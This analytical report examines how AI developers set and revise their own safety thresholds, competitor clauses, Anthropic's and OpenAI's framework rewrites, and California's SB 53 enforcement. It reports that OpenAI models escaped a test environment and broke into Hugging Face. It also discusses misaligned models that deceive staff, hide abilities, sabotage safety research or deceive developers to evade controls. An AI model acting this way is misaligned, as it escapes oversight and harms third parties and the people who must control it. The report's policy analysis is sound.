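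Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision that allows it to lower the recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and set the most detailed conditions. It must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it.

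The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because it sets OpenAI's minimum by the least careful competitor. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

### Could a developer verify what the clauses require?

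Williams and colleagues accept the basic idea that stricter safeguards on one model may be very burdensome and protect nobody if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But they object that a company would have to establish three things before relying on this reasoning, and the frameworks do not explain how.

First, the rival's model has to be over the threshold. Companies struggle to determine whether their own models are, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, and they know far less about a rival's. The rival's published scores may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.

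The company also has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. It can test the rival's product, but some protections can't be seen from outside, and competitors keep many details secret. Two quite different techniques can also work equally well. A company under commercial pressure may overrate its own protections and underrate its competitors'.

Finally, the developer must not add meaningfully to the total risk by lowering its own safeguards. For misuse, Williams and colleagues think this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since models with different strengths may be more useful in combination. A terrorist might also just use the most famous model, so weakening its safeguards could add risk even if a more obscure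 model had none.

The argument is even weaker for other dangers. Harm to users' mental health grows with the number of people exposed, whatever a rival does. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, adding the second raises the chance of at least one escape from 1% to 1.99%.

Even with perfect verification, one careless company could trigger a sudden round of cuts to safeguards, or standards could erode gradually through a series of decisions that each add too little risk to seem meaningful. Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" dynamic. It is the same risk creep that moving baselines produce, but it affects safeguards.

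They report no case in which a company had invoked its clause, and no company appears to have announced one since. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". The lack of announcements is good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have not invoked their formal clauses, because both had promised some public acknowledgement. It is much weaker evidence about the other companies, because a company with a moving baseline takes account of its rivals every time it measures uplift and has nothing to invoke or announce.

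### How Anthropic narrowed its security standard

On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude more insider threats. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

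Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the biological threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that possible. Second, few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. The first reason is incomplete, because a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The second is more persuasive, though it depends on how few those employees are and how well Anthropic watches them.

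People at Anthropic had apparently never agreed on what the old standard meant. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some colleagues thought even skilled employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met without some of its most laborious new controls. The amendment adopted the easier reading just before the standard took effect.

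### What version 3 took out

The much larger revision came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had called its earlier policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and readers took this to mean that it would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3 dropped that language and divided the policy's measures into two sets. Anthropic commits to the first set whatever its rivals do, and this set includes at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second, more ambitious set is now a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will promote these but does not promise to follow them alone. Security at roughly RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop leading state hackers, moved into the second set.

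Williams and Freund point out that this reversed the role of competitors. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model in either case until its protections are strong enough. But it has to act only if it has strong or clear evidence about its competitors, which it admits it will often lack.

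The rewrite also removed AI R&D-4, the threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling out that it had was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company liked. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case showing how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. Anthropic kept only a much higher threshold, for models that would double the pace of AI progress.

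This is the clearest documented example of a developer removing a duty that it was close to incurring. It does not show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid the duty. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that it didn't have to make the full case.

Later revisions tightened some parts of the framework and loosened others. In April 2026, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July, the company clarified that the research threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed at the same pace because other sources of progress had slowed. No revision up to July restored the implied promise to pause.

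### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's verdict

Anthropic argued that risk depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards it expected to need might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND describes its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought an openly weaker promise was better.

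Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the higher capabilities, because finding that they had them would have forced the company, under its old policy, to pause or slow down for little public benefit. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Still, he was a senior employee describing the conflict of interest that critics of self-set thresholds worry about, and his remedy was to make the consequences of an honest finding less severe for the company.

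He also explains why Anthropic did not keep the old policy and use its competitor clause when the time came. He expected that using the clause would alarm nobody, since the company could not prove that the danger was high, and that other developers would learn that companies drop such commitments once they become inconvenient.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) presented the revision as part of a wider loosening of safeguards among AI companies. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the competitor clause had always made the promise conditional. They thought using that clause would have tempted the company to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They preferred an open change, and they valued the new risk reports, which cover some internal models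 as well as public ones and explain why Anthropic proceeded.

They kept several objections. Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and a report admitting this would draw less attention than a pause. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also argue that if the real obstacle is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

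Anthropic's new policy does make it harder to avoid a duty by citing competitors. If an argument about rivals plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can no longer approve the decision by themselves. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also agree, and the report must set out what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and safeguards.

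### OpenAI reaches its top threshold

OpenAI faced a similar problem in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Its framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, which it had not yet done. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

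Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the document after another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rewrite at that moment could weaken the requirements just as a model becomes subject to them. It could equally supply the standard that the old text called for but did not contain. OpenAI did pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

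### Duties that developers could have avoided

Developers do not always avoid a duty when their own frameworks would let them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to Opus 4, GPT-5 and Deep Think, respectively, although none had found that its model was over a threshold.

Anthropic's precaution also had practical effects. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He believes its defences against jailbreaks would be considerably weaker without the policy, because many teams with other priorities had to help build them and a public commitment gave those teams a shared reason to do so. After Anthropic published its account of the safeguards, staff who proposed weakening one were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

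The best argument for letting developers set their own thresholds is that they know which safeguards are feasible, they can correct a bad rule quickly, and a public target can change what a company does even if nobody can enforce it. Karnofsky also expects regulators to find it easier to require practices that companies already follow.

But in each of the generous decisions, the company had the safeguards ready or could add them without delaying the product for long. When the next level could have meant a pause of months or years, Anthropic changed its policy. OpenAI's halted training run is a partial exception, though its weight as evidence depends on what the new framework requires. The evidence so far suggests that companies will accept duties that delay a product briefly or not at all. That is useful, but the higher thresholds exist for duties that may delay a product much longer.

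### Do strict thresholds punish the careful?

Defenders of flexibility reply that a rigid rule would make matters worse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. The disadvantage is greatest for the company that tests most thoroughly, since it is the most likely to discover that its model is dangerous. A rival with cruder tests, or no threshold, carries on and may win that company's customers.

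Whether withdrawing a model raises the total risk depends on the type of harm. Suppose a careful company and a careless one have equally capable models and the same number of users, but the careful company's model causes one accident a year and the careless company's causes three. If the careful company withdraws its model and all its users switch, the careless company's users and accidents both double, so the total rises from four accidents a year to six. A terrorist could already have chosen the careless company's model, so the withdrawal changes little for that kind of misuse, though it removes one possible source of help.

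The argument is therefore strongest for harms that grow with the number of users, but the thresholds compared here mostly concern deliberate attacks. Anthropic's version relies more on the longer-term claim that the world is safer if careful companies stay at the frontier. That may be true, but every company can make the same claim about itself and stands to gain if others believe it.

The case for flexibility has the same problem that GovAI found in the competitor clauses. Karnofsky defends the modest commitments in Anthropic's appendix by arguing that it is very hard to know how good competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their models are. If so, a company will also seldom know enough about a rival's safeguards to justify relaxing its own. The Forum suggests that developers could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry standard and share enough information, publicly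 or privately, for others to check. Developers would have to disclose much more about their safeguards than most did in 2025, and the standard could still fall if they all weakened their safeguards together.

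## What happens when the law enforces each developer's own threshold?

When the law enforces each developer's own threshold, two companies with equally dangerous models can have different legal duties. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it lets them decide what those frameworks contain. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A rival with a weaker framework could have released the same model without facing that accusation.

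### What California can enforce

The California law is SB 53, whose text the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds and how it applies safeguards once it has assessed a model.

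Under SB 53, California cannot reject a developer's threshold as too lax. The law gives no official the power to approve a framework, set a minimum threshold or overrule a determination. The Attorney General can seek penalties if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. Each year, a state department recommends changes to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but not to developers' thresholds.

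Even a framework that ignored thresholds altogether might comply. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the final bill, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could arguably comply by explaining that it has no threshold for a particular danger.

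Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have identical models that can break into well-defended networks. Alder's framework promises to monitor all internal use of such a model, while Birch's does not. If neither company monitors its model, California can fine Alder up to $1 million per violation under SB 53, but it cannot fine Birch for not monitoring. Alder could also remove its promise, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

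### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards its framework sets for that rating. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The missing safeguards were those against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A misaligned model might deceive staff, hide its abilities or sabotage safety research. OpenAI had installed filters and account checks, but those protect against malicious users rather than the model itself.

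The disputed clause is in the cybersecurity section of OpenAI's table of thresholds. It requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model.

OpenAI replied that this duty applies only if the model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It had given this interpretation in the model's system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53.

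Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because one of its earlier, weaker models already led benchmarks for autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

### Which reading is more convincing?

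OpenAI's table lists a capability, the risk it creates and the safeguards required. In the risk column, OpenAI uses the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy and explains that a model able to bypass its technical controls and act alone for long periods could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The safeguards column does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI can point to that column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard is meant for a specific risk, and the risk requires both hacking skill and autonomy, a model with only hacking skill should not need the safeguard.

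But the safeguards column does state other conditions. It requires protection against misuse only for external deployment, for example, so OpenAI could have added one about autonomy. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI can satisfy the duty by demonstrating a lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report, but can't skip the report because the model lacks autonomy.

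A separate table is harder to interpret. It lists OpenAI's "potential response" to long-range autonomy as requiring a misalignment report for any model that is High in any category. If this applies only to autonomous models, OpenAI's reading makes the cybersecurity clause largely redundant. OpenAI could answer that the table describes a possible response, while the cybersecurity clause makes that response compulsory.

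The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, while OpenAI's makes more sense of the clause's purpose. A court could reasonably accept either.

OpenAI's reading still leaves the question of whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company used a different standard of proof for this than for cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

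Some of OpenAI's own evidence weighed against its conclusion. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex's performance in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But OpenAI's definition is demanding. It requires that the model be able to complete a severe attack alone, including by manipulating people if necessary. GPT-5.3-Codex had failed all of Irregular's long, multi-stage challenges, so OpenAI's conclusion may have been correct. If OpenAI had applied its "cannot rule out" rule to autonomy as well, though, it would have struggled to avoid the duty.

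If the duty did apply, OpenAI probably had not met it. The company had monitored internally deployed models for five months, but it reviewed their activity only afterwards. It conceded that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report", but thought the monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to be misaligned.

### What officials have done since

In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any finding on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint since then.

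The same safeguards came into question again in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who argued that a model capable of this attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. That month, OpenAI itself described an internal model designed to work autonomously "for very long periods of time". The company had limited and monitored the model's use, then paused access and strengthened the safeguards when it saw unwanted behaviour.

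The July attack makes OpenAI's February defence hard to reuse. Even on OpenAI's reading, a High model that can work alone for days needs safeguards against misalignment if the company uses it internally on a large scale. The attack does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy in February, because different models carried it out.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued the company in San Francisco, according to Barmann (*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

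California Attorney General Bonta alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company told the public that it kept such tests under strict control, but missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

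The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so SB 53 could still matter in the case. But a nuisance claim does not depend on what a developer promised in its framework, so California could bring one even against a company with no thresholds. That makes nuisance law more even-handed than SB 53. Its weakness is timing, since the state sued here only after an attack.

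### Who would have avoided the complaint?

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind could have faced the Midas Project's complaint over the models they released that month. Anthropic had no cybersecurity threshold to apply to Claude Opus 4.6, and Google DeepMind had judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its CCL.

OpenAI could also have avoided the complaint without making the model any less dangerous. It could have rated GPT-5.3-Codex below High, which it might have justified with Irregular's results, or it could have rewritten the clause before the release and published its reasons.

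SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because it is harder to show that a company has broken a promise to take "appropriate measures" than a promise to install a particular safeguard. The law may also discourage precautionary designations, because a company that acts on uncertain evidence takes on duties it could have postponed by waiting for proof. Johnston thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers, essentially to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

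A developer might also try to keep its legal promises separate from its more ambitious ones. Besides its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a Frontier Governance Framework, which describes losing control of a model in wording close to SB 53's. If a court treated only the Frontier Governance Framework as OpenAI's legal framework, the state could not enforce stricter promises that appear only in the Preparedness Framework. But SB 53 defines a framework broadly enough that both documents might count.

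The fines are probably too small to influence these choices much. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of that. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. Bad publicity may worry a large developer more, but like the fines, it falls on companies whose promises are specific enough for outsiders to check.

### What still restrains a lenient developer?

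SB 53 imposes some duties that a developer cannot avoid by writing a weak framework. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and when it releases a model it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. These duties make concealing a dangerous test result riskier. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, and evidence near a threshold is often ambiguous enough to make a lenient verdict reasonable.

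Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which SB 53 sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in lost property. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not qualify unless it involved such deception.

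Employees may be a better check. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, even if their company has fully followed its framework. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to compare companies.

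A precautionary rating can hurt or help a developer's reputation. OpenAI's precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex exposed it to criticism, but the biosecurity specialist Nikki Teran had praised its similar rating of ChatGPT agent. A company that gives no rating may avoid being accused of breaking its own rules, but critics can still ask why it has no such rules.

### Can anyone outside the company question the verdict?

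An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030. The auditors would have assessed whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis of that draft. The auditors could have questioned OpenAI's reading of its misalignment clause, but not Anthropic's lack of a cybersecurity threshold. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill.

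New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These duties give officials information sooner, but developers still set their own thresholds.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, and the law firm Morrison Foerster says it is the first US state to do so. If auditors use the developer's own framework as their standard, they can test only whether the developer followed it. For example, they could check whether Anthropic's rule allowed it to clear Claude Sonnet 4 on the evidence it had. To judge whether Anthropic had put the threshold in the right place, they would need a standard from outside the company.

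The European Commission is in the strongest position to question a developer's verdict. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lets them define their own risk levels. But since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

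The Commission could therefore give two companies' models the same tests and disagree with either developer's verdict. Neither California's law nor an audit of compliance allows such a direct comparison. But to treat the companies equally, the Commission would also have to judge both models against one threshold, which the Code does not provide.
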